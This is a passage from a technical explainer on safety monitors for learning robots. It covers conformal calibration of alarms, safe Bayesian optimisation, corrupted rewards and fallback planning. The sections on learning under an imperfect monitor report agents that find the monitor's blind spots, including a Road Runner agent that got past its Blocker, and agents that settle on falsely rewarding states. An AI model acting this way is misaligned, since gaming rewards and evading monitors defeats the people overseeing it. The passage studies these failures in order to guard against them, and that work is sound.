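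The method works because a new successful run should be much like the recorded ones, so its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 49th recorded score only if it takes one of the top two places, which happens with probability 2/51, or 3.9 percent. The scores don't need to follow a bell curve. Even a useless score keeps false alarms within the limit, but it misses most failures.

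The added 1 in the formula matters when there are few recordings. With 50 runs, omitting it would give the 48th score and a limit of 5.9 percent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects failures from the relations between objects in a scene, omits it and treats the resulting error level as approximate.

With ten calibration runs, an α of 0.05 would require the 11th-lowest score, which does not exist. Even setting the alarm threshold at the highest of the ten scores limits false alarms only to one run in 11, or about 9 percent. Both Agia and colleagues and Römer and colleagues had just ten successful runs for calibration on their real robots, so neither could guarantee a 5 percent limit there.

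Taking the highest score from each run matters because a monitor checks the robot many times, and each check could raise a false alarm. One version of FIPER instead sets a threshold for each moment of the run from the recorded scores for that moment. This is the version that raised false alarms in 35 percent of successful runs. It gave the best balance between accuracy and early warning, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate over a whole run.

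Two other versions of FIPER do have a guarantee. Römer and colleagues set limits between 1 and 10 percent on their false alarms, but the two versions raised false alarms in 13 and 16 percent of successful runs. The most likely reason is that most of the test runs used altered objects or positions and the calibration runs did not. Römer and colleagues also trained the input score on the calibration runs, which violates the first step of the recipe.

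Mootz and colleagues point out that the limit is also an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have recorded. If the designers set their threshold at the 49th of 50 scores, it has about a 28 percent chance of giving false alarms in more than 5 percent of successful runs, and a 3 percent chance of doing so in more than 10 percent.

### Limiting misses

A threshold based on successful runs limits false alarms but does not guarantee a limit on misses. To limit misses, the designers need recorded failures. They sort the scores of the n failures from lowest to highest and take the one at position ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋, where δ is the largest acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding down. The monitor raises an alarm at or above that score.

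The position must be at least 1, so the designers need at least 1/δ − 1 recorded failures. That is 99 failures for a 1 percent limit and 999 for a 0.1 percent limit. Because producing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, Römer and colleagues chose a method that needs none.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) presents an early warning system of this kind. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person marks the states where the robot is going wrong, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the robot comes close enough to one of those states. If a fraction β of all runs would become unsafe, and at most a fraction ε of those go without a warning, then at most εβ of all runs become unsafe without a warning. With β at 20 percent and ε at 5 percent, the limit is 1 percent. The limit covers only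 dangers that the person would have recognised.

### Latent safety filters

A monitor that judges whether the robot has already failed would act too late. A latent safety filter, like those in the experiment with the hot wax, uses a world model to look ahead. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, describe how it works. A classifier gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure. The filter then learns a value V(z) that, apart from a term that gives less weight to the distant future, satisfies

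V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), highest V(next z) over all actions }

The value of a state, V, is the smallest safety margin the robot will have if it acts as safely as it can from then on. A robot 30 cm from the edge of a staircase and moving too fast to stop has a positive margin but a negative value. The filter predicts the state that a proposed action will lead to and checks that state's value. If the value is too low, the filter replaces the action with the one that leads to the highest value.

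AnySafe lets a user specify what to avoid with an image, such as one of objects pushed into a forbidden part of a table. The margin then depends on how similar the current latent state is to that image. Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the similarity threshold on pairs of states that count as the same failure, so the guarantee covers the similarity measure. But the filter applies the threshold to V, a learned approximation whose error they assume is small.

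Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters directly on dangerous actions, one from each of 598 recorded episodes in their simulated maze. In the comparison described earlier, where the miss limit was 2 percent, the filter with a separate network trained on safety labels refused about half as many safe actions as the filter that used the planner's own latent state. Stricter limits widened the gap between them:

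| Miss limit | Recorded failures needed | Safe actions refused, planner's latent state | Safe actions refused, separate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 | 10.5 percent | 7.2 percent |
| 5 percent | 19 | 19.5 percent | 11.4 percent |
| 2 percent | 49 | 30.2 percent | 16.1 percent |
| 1 percent | 99 | 40.2 percent | 20.5 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 199 | 55.5 percent | 24.7 percent |
| 0.2 percent | 499 | 66.8 percent | 28.0 percent |

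The difference also affected how well the planner steered the ball through the maze, because the ball braked whenever a filter blocked an action. When the goal was reachable, the planner reached it in 72 percent of episodes without a filter, 39 percent with the filter on the planner's latent state and 72 percent with the separate network. In these episodes, the filter on the planner's latent state brought the planner to a standstill 61 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the separate network. Across all episodes, the ball hit a wall or the block in about 48 percent without a filter, 4 percent with the filter on the planner's latent state and 7 percent with the separate network.

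A collision rate of 7 percent is consistent with a miss limit of 2 percent, because the limit applies to each dangerous action and an episode can contain up to 60 actions. The calibration data also came from random actions, whereas the planner chooses actions that lead towards the goal. Mootz and colleagues leave a guarantee for the planner's actions to future work. Their results come from one maze and one world model.

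### How a new fault breaks the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that the recorded scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely. If they are not exchangeable, the new score is not equally likely to take each place in the ranking.

Suppose the designers of the staircase robot lock its wheels and place it at 99 random positions less than 20 cm from the edge. A forward action would be catastrophic from any of them, but the locked wheels let the designers record 99 dangerous situations without a fall. The highest of the 99 range readings is 27 cm, so the monitor blocks forward actions at any reading up to 27 cm. If the sensor is healthy and later positions are similar to these, the monitor's miss rate is at most 1 percent on average.

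If the sensor then freezes at 50 cm, the monitor misses every catastrophic action. The calculation was correct, but the new readings no longer come from the same source as the recorded ones. More recordings with a healthy sensor would not help. Even if the sensor were frozen in one recording in 1,000, there would be about a 90% chance that a set of 99 recordings contained no frozen reading.

A fault can also lower a score that the designers calibrated on successful runs. A frozen image of an ordinary scene looks familiar, and a policy that keeps receiving it may keep making similar plans. FIPER's two scores and Sentinel's consistency score could then stay low while the arm responds to a scene that no longer exists. The limit on false alarms might still hold, but it would not help the monitors detect the fault.

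*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a failure detector for a two-armed robot and lists sensor drift and hardware wear among the changes that can make the detector's error rates wrong. It suggests recalibration for robots that stay in use for a long time. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) limits its guarantee to successful runs under familiar conditions. For altered conditions, it keeps the same threshold and reports only the detector's test performance.

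### Calibrating on altered conditions

Designers can prepare for some changes by including them in the recordings. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds runs with distracting objects or reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration data of SAFE, a 2025 failure detector for vision-language-action models. SAFE feeds a model's internal activations to a small neural network, trained on successful and failed runs, that scores how likely the current run is to fail. The alarm threshold at each point in a run is the average score of successful runs at that point, plus a margin set by conformal prediction.

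Rajaprakash and colleagues tested both detectors on simulated LIBERO tasks and on a real Franka arm that picked up objects and put them down. The tests on the real arm included new objects, clutter and different lighting. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector:

F1 = 2 × failures caught / (2 × failures caught + misses + false alarms)

The table gives the average F1 score over settings of α from 0.1 to 0.9.

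| Policy | Alarm in every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every case, but with π0 on the real arm its F1 score was well below that of a detector that raises an alarm in every run. Such a detector is useless in practice, but it scores well because more than half of those runs failed and F1 doesn't count successful runs in which a detector correctly raises no alarm. SAFECAST's lower score means it missed many failures.

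Adding altered runs to the calibration data can also make a monitor less sensitive. With π0 on the real arm and α at 0.05, F1 was 0.41 when only the training data included altered runs, and 0.24 when the calibration data did too. The successful altered runs probably had higher scores, which would raise the threshold and make the monitor miss more failures.

In simulation, recording a larger collection of altered scenes and instructions generally gave worse results than recording only distracting objects and reworded instructions. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore exchangeability when conditions change in arbitrary ways, and that it may do badly on changes missing from the recordings.

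### Thresholds that adapt

Some monitors keep adjusting after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) updates a monitor's danger score after each run, using only whether the run succeeded. It sets the alarm threshold with adaptive conformal inference, which keeps the long-run error rate near a chosen value even when the data change. The paper also describes ARMADA, which moves its threshold after misses and false alarms, and AdaptNC, which adapts both the score and the threshold.

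A simple version for the staircase robot shows how such a guarantee can survive a sensor fault. The monitor starts by blocking forward actions at readings up to 27 cm, and the designers want it to miss 1 percent of catastrophic actions. After each miss, the monitor raises the blocking distance by 4.95 cm. After each catastrophic action it blocks, it lowers the distance by 0.05 cm. After N catastrophic proposals and M misses, the total change is

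5 × (M − N/100) cm

If the monitor misses more than 1 percent, the blocking distance rises until it exceeds every possible reading and the misses stop. If it misses less, the distance falls until misses begin again. The miss rate therefore settles at 1 percent in the long run, however the sensor behaves.

But the monitor has to miss catastrophic actions to adapt. If the sensor freezes at 50 cm, the blocking distance reaches 50 cm only after five misses, each a fall down the stairs. After someone repairs the sensor, the monitor must correctly block 495 catastrophic actions before the distance returns to 27 cm. The update also requires knowing which blocked actions were really catastrophic, and blocking an action prevents anyone from seeing its outcome. Adaptive thresholds therefore suit failures that do little damage when repeated, such as dropping a block, and that someone can label afterwards.

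## What happens when a robot learns under an imperfect monitor

A monitor that improves only after missing catastrophic actions is no use to a robot learning beside a staircase. The robot has to be safe from its first trial, yet it has to try things it has never done. Suppose it is learning how fast it can drive towards the edge before braking at a fixed mark. Higher speeds earn more reward but make the robot slide further. After each test drive, it measures its safety margin, which is its distance to the edge minus the required 10 cm.

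### Trying only what looks safe

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, lets a robot try a new setting only if earlier measurements make it very likely to be safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the algorithm to handle several safety limits at once and tested it on a drone.

SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown curve from a few noisy measurements. The model assumes that similar settings give similar results, so its predictions are precise near settings the robot has tried and vague elsewhere. For each setting a, it gives a best estimate μ(a) of the safety margin and a standard deviation σ(a). The robot may try the setting only if

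μ(a) − βσ(a) ≥ 0

The left side is the lower end of a confidence interval for the margin, and a larger β widens the interval. With several safety limits, the setting must pass this test for each.

Suppose the designers know that 0.20 m/s is safe, and the robot measures a margin of 30 cm at that speed. The measurement noise is 5 cm and β is 2. The designers also assume that margins typically lie within about 20 cm of zero, and that the margins at speeds 0.10 m/s apart have a correlation of 0.61. The model then gives these intervals:

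| Speed (m/s) | Best estimate of margin (cm) | Interval (cm) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 28 | 19 to 38 | Allow |
| 0.25 | 25 | 4 to 46 | Allow |
| 0.30 | 17 | −15 to 49 | Block |

If the robot tries 0.25 m/s and measures a margin of 27 cm, the interval at 0.30 m/s shrinks to between 1 and 38 cm, and the robot may try that speed next.

SafeOpt narrows the allowed settings to those that could be the best and those that could show further settings to be safe, then tries the one with the widest interval. Early on, this is usually a setting at the boundary of the region classified as safe, so SafeOpt depends heavily on its intervals being right.

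With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every setting the robot tries is safe, however many it tries. This guarantee requires at least one setting that the designers know to be safe. The measurement errors must also average zero, with large errors no more common than under a bell curve. Finally, the designers must know a limit B on how irregular the true safety curve is, and set

β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

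Here s is the size of the noise, and γ is the most information the measurements so far could have given about the curve.

A biased sensor violates the requirement that errors average to zero. If the range sensor reads 15 cm too long, further test drives only narrow the interval around a curve that is 15 cm too high. SafeOpt could eventually accept a speed with a true margin of −15 cm, which would put the robot 5 cm past the edge.

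### A drone that tuned itself

The drone was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 with four propellers, and overhead cameras tracked its position accurately. In each flight, it had to move one metre sideways within five seconds. The first control program had two adjustable settings. The safety limit was that the drone must not perform much worse than it had with its initial settings. SafeOpt found good settings in 30 flights without breaking the limit, although the range it could choose from included settings certain to cause a crash.

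Berkenkamp and colleagues then switched to a more sophisticated control program and measured performance by the drone's average distance from its target position. When they based the safety limit on this measure alone, the drone crashed. Aggressive settings scored well on this measure but amplified small measurement errors into violent movements. After they added a limit on how fast the drone could rotate, SafeOpt stopped before reaching the dangerous settings. Better cameras would probably not have prevented the crash, because the original limit did not cover the violent movements that made the drone unsafe.

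With the extra limit, the drone also learned to fly in a circle at 1 m/s. SafeOpt then used those results to choose safe settings for higher speeds, and the drone reached 1.8 m/s without breaking its limits.

The flights show that the method is practical, but they do not test the full guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 because the theoretical value can be too cautious for experiments. With β at 2, a setting that only just passes the test has about a 2.3 percent chance of being unsafe, even if the model is right. If all 30 flights had used such settings and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe flight would have been about 50 percent.

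### Why noise rules out certainty

Without measurement noise, s is zero and β equals B, so every setting SafeOpt tries is certain to be safe if the other assumptions hold. With noise, certainty is impossible because an unsafe setting can produce a measurement that looks safe.

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, point out that designers rarely know B, because it describes the curve the robot is trying to learn. Their method doesn't need B, but it allows a chosen share α of trials to be unsafe. It adjusts β using a form of conformal prediction similar to the adaptive thresholds described earlier. β rises after an unsafe trial and falls slightly after a safe one. After too many unsafe trials, β becomes infinite and the robot returns to the settings its designers knew were safe. When there is no noise, this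 keeps the share of unsafe trials at or below α, whatever the shape of the curve.

When measurements are noisy, the robot cannot be sure which of its past trials were unsafe. The method therefore counts a trial as safe only if the measured margin reaches a buffer. For 25 test drives with 5 cm of noise, a buffer of about 13 cm gives a 90 percent chance that no unsafe drive is counted as safe. With α at 10 percent, the designers can then be 90 percent sure that at most two of the 25 drives are unsafe, which on the landing could still mean two falls.

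Zhang and colleagues compared the conformal method with SafeOpt on artificial curves. In one test without noise, the Gaussian process modeled the safety curve as smoother than it was, with correlations between settings extending three times as far as they should have. SafeOpt is designed to avoid all unsafe trials, but for a considerable part of the run, more than 30 percent of its trials so far had been unsafe. The conformal method stayed within its limit of 30 percent throughout.

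In another test with the same wrong assumption about the curve, more noise made SafeOpt safer. Because the size of the noise was known, SafeOpt widened its intervals to match. This made it more cautious, which also protected it from the overconfidence that such an assumption can cause.

The conformal method's buffer does not protect against a silent fault, because the method assumes errors are independent between trials and large errors are rare. If the range sensor gets stuck reporting a comfortable distance, every later drive counts as safe, and β falls when it should rise.

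### When the robot can only estimate the limit

Some safety limits involve a quantity that the robot never measures. Suppose the designers require a new braking program to stop the robot at least as far from the edge as the old program would have from the same starting point. The robot can run only one program on each drive, so it never measures where the other would have stopped it.

Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, address limits of this kind, such as a rule that a new medical treatment must not be much worse than the standard one. For the robot, the method would work as follows:

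1. Use recordings of the old program to estimate how far from the edge it would have stopped.
2. Add a margin by conformal prediction, so that the true distance exceeds the result with a probability of at most ε.
3. Treat the new program as unsafe if it stops closer to the edge than this cautious estimate, allowing for any tolerance the designers have set.
4. Lower the permitted rate of detected violations from α to (α − ε)/(1 − ε), to leave room for those the estimate fails to reveal.

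With α at 5 percent and ε at 1 percent, the permitted rate of detected violations is about 4 percent. If a limit depends on four such estimates, the rate falls to about 1 percent, which leaves the robot little room to experiment.

In tests with a chemical-reaction simulator and a collection of film ratings, the method kept violations below the chosen rate. Most of the violations it flagged were false alarms, because its estimates were cautious. If they are too cautious, the method keeps returning to the old program and learns little. The guarantee holds only if the recordings match current conditions or the designers know how to reweight them. The robot cannot discover a bad estimate through experience, because it never sees the outcome it is estimating.

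### When the robot slips during a trial

SafeOpt assumes that the robot can try exactly the setting it chooses. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) deals with robots that may end up somewhere unexpected, such as a rover skidding on sand. The robot uses a Gaussian process to predict how dangerous each place is. In the basic version of the method, a place counts as safe to visit only if the danger there is below a set limit and the robot can get there and return to its starting area without a slip carrying it into an unsafe place.

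Suppose a forward action on the landing usually moves the robot 20 cm but sometimes makes it slide 40 cm. If the robot is 50 cm from the edge, it must consider that it could end up 10 cm from the edge as well as 30 cm. If it could not get back safely from 10 cm, it should not take the action.

Shinde and colleagues tested the approach in simulation and demonstrated it on a real robot arm handling unfamiliar objects. Their method assumes that the robot observes its state fully and knows the probability of each possible movement, so it accounts for slipping wheels but not for a frozen range sensor.

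### How learning finds a monitor's mistakes

SafeOpt changes a few settings between trials, whereas a reinforcement learner chooses an action at every step and repeats actions that earn reward. A blocked action usually earns little, so the learner gradually favours situations where the monitor blocks less often. Some of these situations are safe, but in others the monitor is wrongly allowing unsafe actions.

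Suppose sunlight falls on a strip of the landing, and the glare makes the range sensor read 120 cm even at the edge. Elsewhere, the monitor stops the robot before it gets too close to the edge. On the sunlit strip, the robot can keep driving, cover more ground and earn more reward. It may learn to prefer the strip well before its first fall. The robot would then repeatedly drive where the monitor fails, even if the monitor was almost always right while the robot drove at random.

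Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, observed a learning program exploiting a monitor in this way in a video game. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the program play and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. The program also lost reward for each attempt. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, on the person's decisions, and it took over the supervision. They set its alarm threshold low, accepting false blocks to avoid misses.

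The researchers chose a catastrophe for each of three Atari games. In Pong, the player's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, the player must not lose a life on the first level, which usually happens when a coyote catches it.

Without supervision, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With supervision, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but at ten decisions a second the lower rate would still mean a death about every 17 minutes.

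With an earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker, deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the rate rose almost to the level of an unsupervised program. Dying at the right moment in the game lets the player repeat part of the first level and collect more points than it would on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of exploiting this loophole, but the program eventually learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker probably failed because this position looked unlike its training examples.

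The program tried actions partly at random, and when one got past the Blocker and earned points, ordinary learning made it more frequent. This process needed no information about the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labeling errors in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

Not every monitor has a weakness that a learner can find. The Pong Blocker prevented every catastrophe, even when supervising a program that had earned rewards for causing them. But the forbidden zone in Pong is very simple, and the Blocker received exact images from the game. The Road Runner failure was a mistake in classifying correct images. A robot's monitor can make the same kind of mistake, and sensor faults add more errors for the learner to find.

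Short tests could easily miss a late failure like the one in Road Runner. At ten decisions a second, a robot would take more than 18 days to make 16 million decisions. The three-hour sessions in Shithil and Liu's USB experiment were long enough to show that the monitor helped, but perhaps too short for the arm to find a rare way past it.

### Why a penalty alone does not keep a learner safe

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a learner could do without the Blocker once it had been penalised for bad actions. They penalised one version of each program for causing a catastrophe but did not block its actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward that a catastrophe could lead to. These programs caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but never stopped causing them.

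In Pong, the program kept attempting catastrophic actions because it forgot to avoid them. Once it had learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, it rarely experienced the penalty, and further learning gradually undid what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. With the Blocker in place, it still attempted about one catastrophe per 100 games. The attempts stopped only when the experimenters switched off both further learning and the random choice of actions. A monitor therefore has to stay on for as long as the robot keeps learning, even long after its last dangerous attempt.

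Training a monitor in this way can also take a great deal of human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took a little over four hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempt × 120 attempts). It was this quick because an untrained program attempts catastrophes often. Once the program had learned to avoid them, there were about 100,000 observations for each attempt. Collecting the same 120 examples would then have taken about 110 days, so gathering training data for a monitor takes much longer when the robot already behaves well.

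### Rewards that are wrong in the same place every time

Sensor errors can also affect the reward. The Blocker, for example, gives a penalty only when it recognises a catastrophic action. If glare hides the edge of the landing from a similar monitor, the monitor neither stops nor penalises the robot, and the edge looks more rewarding than it is.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this problem as a corrupt-reward Markov decision process. Each state s has a true reward, and a corruption function C_s turns it into the reward that the learner observes:

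observed reward = C_s(true reward)

In most states, C_s might leave the reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, water from a shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward for as long as the robot stands there, so C_s turns every true reward into 1 in that state.

Random noise can also mislead a learner, but only for a while. Suppose the staircase robot tests ten equally safe routes once each, with 5 cm of noise in the measured margin. The route that looks safest will on average seem about 8 cm safer than it is, because the robot has picked the highest of ten noisy measurements. If it tests each route 25 times, this falls to about 1.5 cm. But if the sensor always reads 15 cm too long on one route, more tests only make the robot surer that this route is the safest. Designers can allow for noise once they know its size, but a systematic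 error keeps drawing the learner back to the situations where the sensor is wrong.

Everitt and colleagues measure the harm by regret, the amount of true reward a learner loses compared with one that knew the true rewards from the start. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. This is because the observed rewards then give no information about the true ones. If a robot avoids the shower because its reward might be false, and bakes cakes instead, the reward for the cakes may be the false one.

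Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that an ordinary learner can still have almost the largest possible regret, even if many states have high true rewards and the learner can never get trapped. The same is true of a learner that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward. Without a way to tell which states are corrupt, either learner can settle on the state with the highest observed reward, even though that reward is false.

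### Richer data and random choice

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so if the reward signal there is corrupt, the robot has no other evidence to check it against. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is to let the robot learn about a state from elsewhere. For instance, a person could evaluate a recording of the robot's behaviour after the robot has returned to a laboratory where its sensors are known to work.

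Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The learner can work out the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from at least one state known to be sound, or from more than 2q states. In the second case, most of the observations are sure to be correct, so the learner can go with the majority. If every state meets one of these conditions, and the learner can always get from any state to any other, its average regret falls to zero over time. On the landing, a camera on the far wall could check what happens on the sunlit strip, provided the same glare does not affect the camera.

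Learning from human behaviour may not provide enough independent evidence. If a robot watches a person to find out what they want, it learns from each action mainly about the states that the person could reach next. The robot may have to observe those actions from the place where its sensors are wrong.

The second remedy, quantilisation, needs no extra data. The learner picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest. If the sunlit strip is one of 100 routes above the threshold, the robot picks it 1 percent of the time, even if it has the highest score. When at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and high true rewards are common, average regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

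Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. Some tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Each learner ran 100 times, for a million steps each time. Q-learning and softmax are standard methods that favour actions with high observed rewards.

| Learner | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
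| Softmax | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilisation, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The softmax agent chose more randomly but still spent most of its time there, so randomness alone is not enough. The quantilising agent did much better on average, although its results varied widely between runs.

Quantilisation limits average losses but does not rule out catastrophes. A 1 percent chance of choosing a route that ends in a fall is far too high. The learner also visits every state at least once before it chooses, which is harmless in a grid world without traps but would send the staircase robot over the edge. The robot would first need a separate way to exclude catastrophic states, and a monitor with the same faulty sensor could not reliably exclude them.

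### How a better controller can make its monitor less effective

A monitor can become less effective even if the controller it supervises never exploits its mistakes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied this with a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used lidar to detect obstacles and apply the emergency brakes. They measured the monitor's coverage:

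coverage = crashes the monitor prevented / crashes that would have happened without it

A monitor's coverage depends on which mistakes the controller makes. Suppose a monitor prevents 99 percent of crashes in easy situations, such as a parked car straight ahead, but only 20 percent in hard ones. The table gives invented figures for the same distance driven before and after extra training.

| Controller | Easy situations | Hard situations | Crashes without monitor | Crashes with monitor | Coverage |
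|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 100 | 8.9 | 91 percent |
| After training | 10 | 15 | 25 | 12.1 | 52 percent |

The extra training makes the controller four times as safe on its own, but the car with its monitor crashes more often. The controller has learned to avoid the mistakes the monitor was good at catching, but has become slightly worse in situations the monitor handles badly. An engineer who assumed that coverage was still 91 percent would predict about two crashes after training, when the actual number is 12.

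To look for this effect, Terrosi and colleagues saved the neural network at several stages of training and tested each version on the same set of journeys. They first ran each journey without the monitor and recorded the controller's actions. If the car crashed, they replayed the journey with the monitor and let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Without this restriction, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard being tested.

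The experiment showed that further training of the controller could make the monitor less effective. In some cases, the controller by itself became safer while the car as a whole became less safe. The simulated controller was still at an early stage of training, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is in finished vehicles. If a robot keeps learning, a miss rate measured last month may no longer apply, even if the monitor, its sensors and the surroundings have not changed.

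The replays also left out crashes that the monitor itself might cause. As a controller improves, it may learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that trigger the emergency brakes. A car that brakes suddenly can be hit from behind.

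## What the robot should do when the monitor is in doubt

Sudden braking is risky for a car in traffic, but it is usually the best response for a slow robot on an empty landing. When the monitor is in doubt, the robot can also slow down, ignore the suspect sensor, switch to a simpler controller or ask a person. A fallback is useless if it depends on the faulty sensor or takes more time than the robot has.

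The table compares the staircase robot's options when its monitor flags the range sensor as possibly unreliable. It assumes that the robot is driving at 0.5 m/s and that its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second.

| Fallback | What it still needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Working brakes | 0.5 seconds |
| Slow down to 0.1 m/s | Wheel-speed sensors and a range sensor that is only noisy | 0.4 seconds to slow down, 2.5 seconds to average 25 readings |
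| Ignore the suspect sensor | Other sensors that can measure the distance | As long as it takes to identify the faulty one |
| Back away with a simple controller | Wheel sensors and a clear path behind | About 2 seconds |
| Ask a person | A view of the landing that does not depend on the range sensor | Several seconds or more |

The robot can stop in 12.5 cm without knowing where the edge is. Slowing down gives it time to average out noise, but if the sensor has frozen, slowing down only delays the fall. A robot 50 cm from the edge would go over after about four seconds instead of one.

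The robot can keep working if it ignores the faulty sensor, but it may ignore a working one by mistake. On flight 888T, a majority vote would have discarded the only angle-of-attack sensor that still worked.

Backing away also tests the sensor, because the residual test can detect a frozen reading once the robot moves.

### When stopping is unsafe

A drone that switches off its motors 10 metres up hits the ground 1.4 seconds later at about 50 km/h. A walking robot collapses if it loses power, because its joints go slack. An arm with brakes on its joints can hold its position without power, but it drops its load if the gripper needs power to stay closed. Safety standards therefore distinguish cutting the power at once from bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. Even a controlled stop can be the wrong response, as in the hot-wax experiment, where the pan overheated unless the arm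 lifted it.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers decide in advance how an industrial robot may leave an action it has begun. They should then, at random moments, withdraw the robot's permission to act, compare its behaviour with the plan, and record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors.

After a fault, a fail-safe design moves the robot to a state that remains safe without further control, such as standing still on a landing. A fail-operational design keeps the robot working, perhaps less well. This usually takes more hardware, such as a third range sensor to help identify which of the other two is wrong when their readings differ. If one of the three fails, the robot loses this check, so it must stop at the next fault.

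A drone needs some of both, because it has to keep operating after a fault until it reaches a place where it can safely switch off. That place may be out of reach if the drone starts looking for it only after the fault.

### Keeping a way out

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) solves this problem by restricting the robot's normal plan. In model predictive control (MPC), a robot uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

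The designers first choose the largest error they will tolerate in the state estimate. They also choose a recovery region, a set of states in which a simple controller can keep the robot safe using only the sensors that the designers expect to keep working. For a delivery drone, this could be the ground in an open field, where the drone needs no camera to avoid obstacles.

At every step, the robot then does the following:

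1. It makes a normal plan for its task and a fallback plan that does not use the vulnerable sensors.
2. It checks that the fallback plan would work from every state within the error bound and under every disturbance the designers allow for, such as wind.
3. It carries out the first action, which must be the same in both plans.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the robot continues with the fallback plan it has already made. Otherwise, it makes two new plans.

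Let R_k be the set of states the robot could be in after k steps of the fallback plan, X the set of safe states and X_R the recovery region. The two plans must satisfy

R_k ⊆ X for k = 0, 1, …, T

R_(T+1) ⊆ X_R

first normal action = first fallback action

The symbol ⊆ means that the first set is contained in the second. The shared first action matters because the robot learns of a fault only after it has acted. By then its new state estimate may be useless, but it can still follow the old fallback plan, which started from a good estimate.

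On the landing, the fallback plan is to brake. Suppose the error bound is 15 cm, the required clearance is 10 cm and the robot decides ten times a second. At an estimated 30 cm from the edge, the robot has 5 cm to complete one more step and brake, so its speed limit is 0.23 m/s. At 50 cm, the limit is 0.61 m/s, so it can drive at its usual 0.5 m/s.

If the sensor freezes at 50 cm, the error exceeds the bound 0.4 seconds later, when the robot is really 30 cm from the edge. An alarm at that moment lets the robot stop about 18 cm from the edge. Without one, it goes over the edge 0.6 seconds later.

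Sinha and colleagues tested the new planner on a simulated drone with a perfect monitor. In one test, the drone's vision failed as it was landing. The new planner aborted the landing and flew away, while a planner that always trusted the vision system crashed. In another test, the drone had to cross a road where it must not land. With the new planner, it slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had a fallback plan to land on the far side. A planner that looked for a fallback only after the vision failed came down on the road.

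### Calibrating the alarm

Real monitors are imperfect, so Sinha and colleagues calibrate the alarm with conformal prediction. They record runs under a supervisor program that has access to the true state and starts the fallback as soon as the estimation error exceeds the bound. For each run in which this happens, they keep the monitor's anomaly score at the moment the fallback starts. With 99 such scores and δ set to 4 percent, the monitor raises an alarm when a new score exceeds the fourth-lowest.

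Only the first moment of each fault matters, because a timely alarm ends normal operation. This avoids the problem of checking the monitor many times in one run. With n recorded faults, the probability that the robot stays within its limits for the whole run is at least

1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − TV

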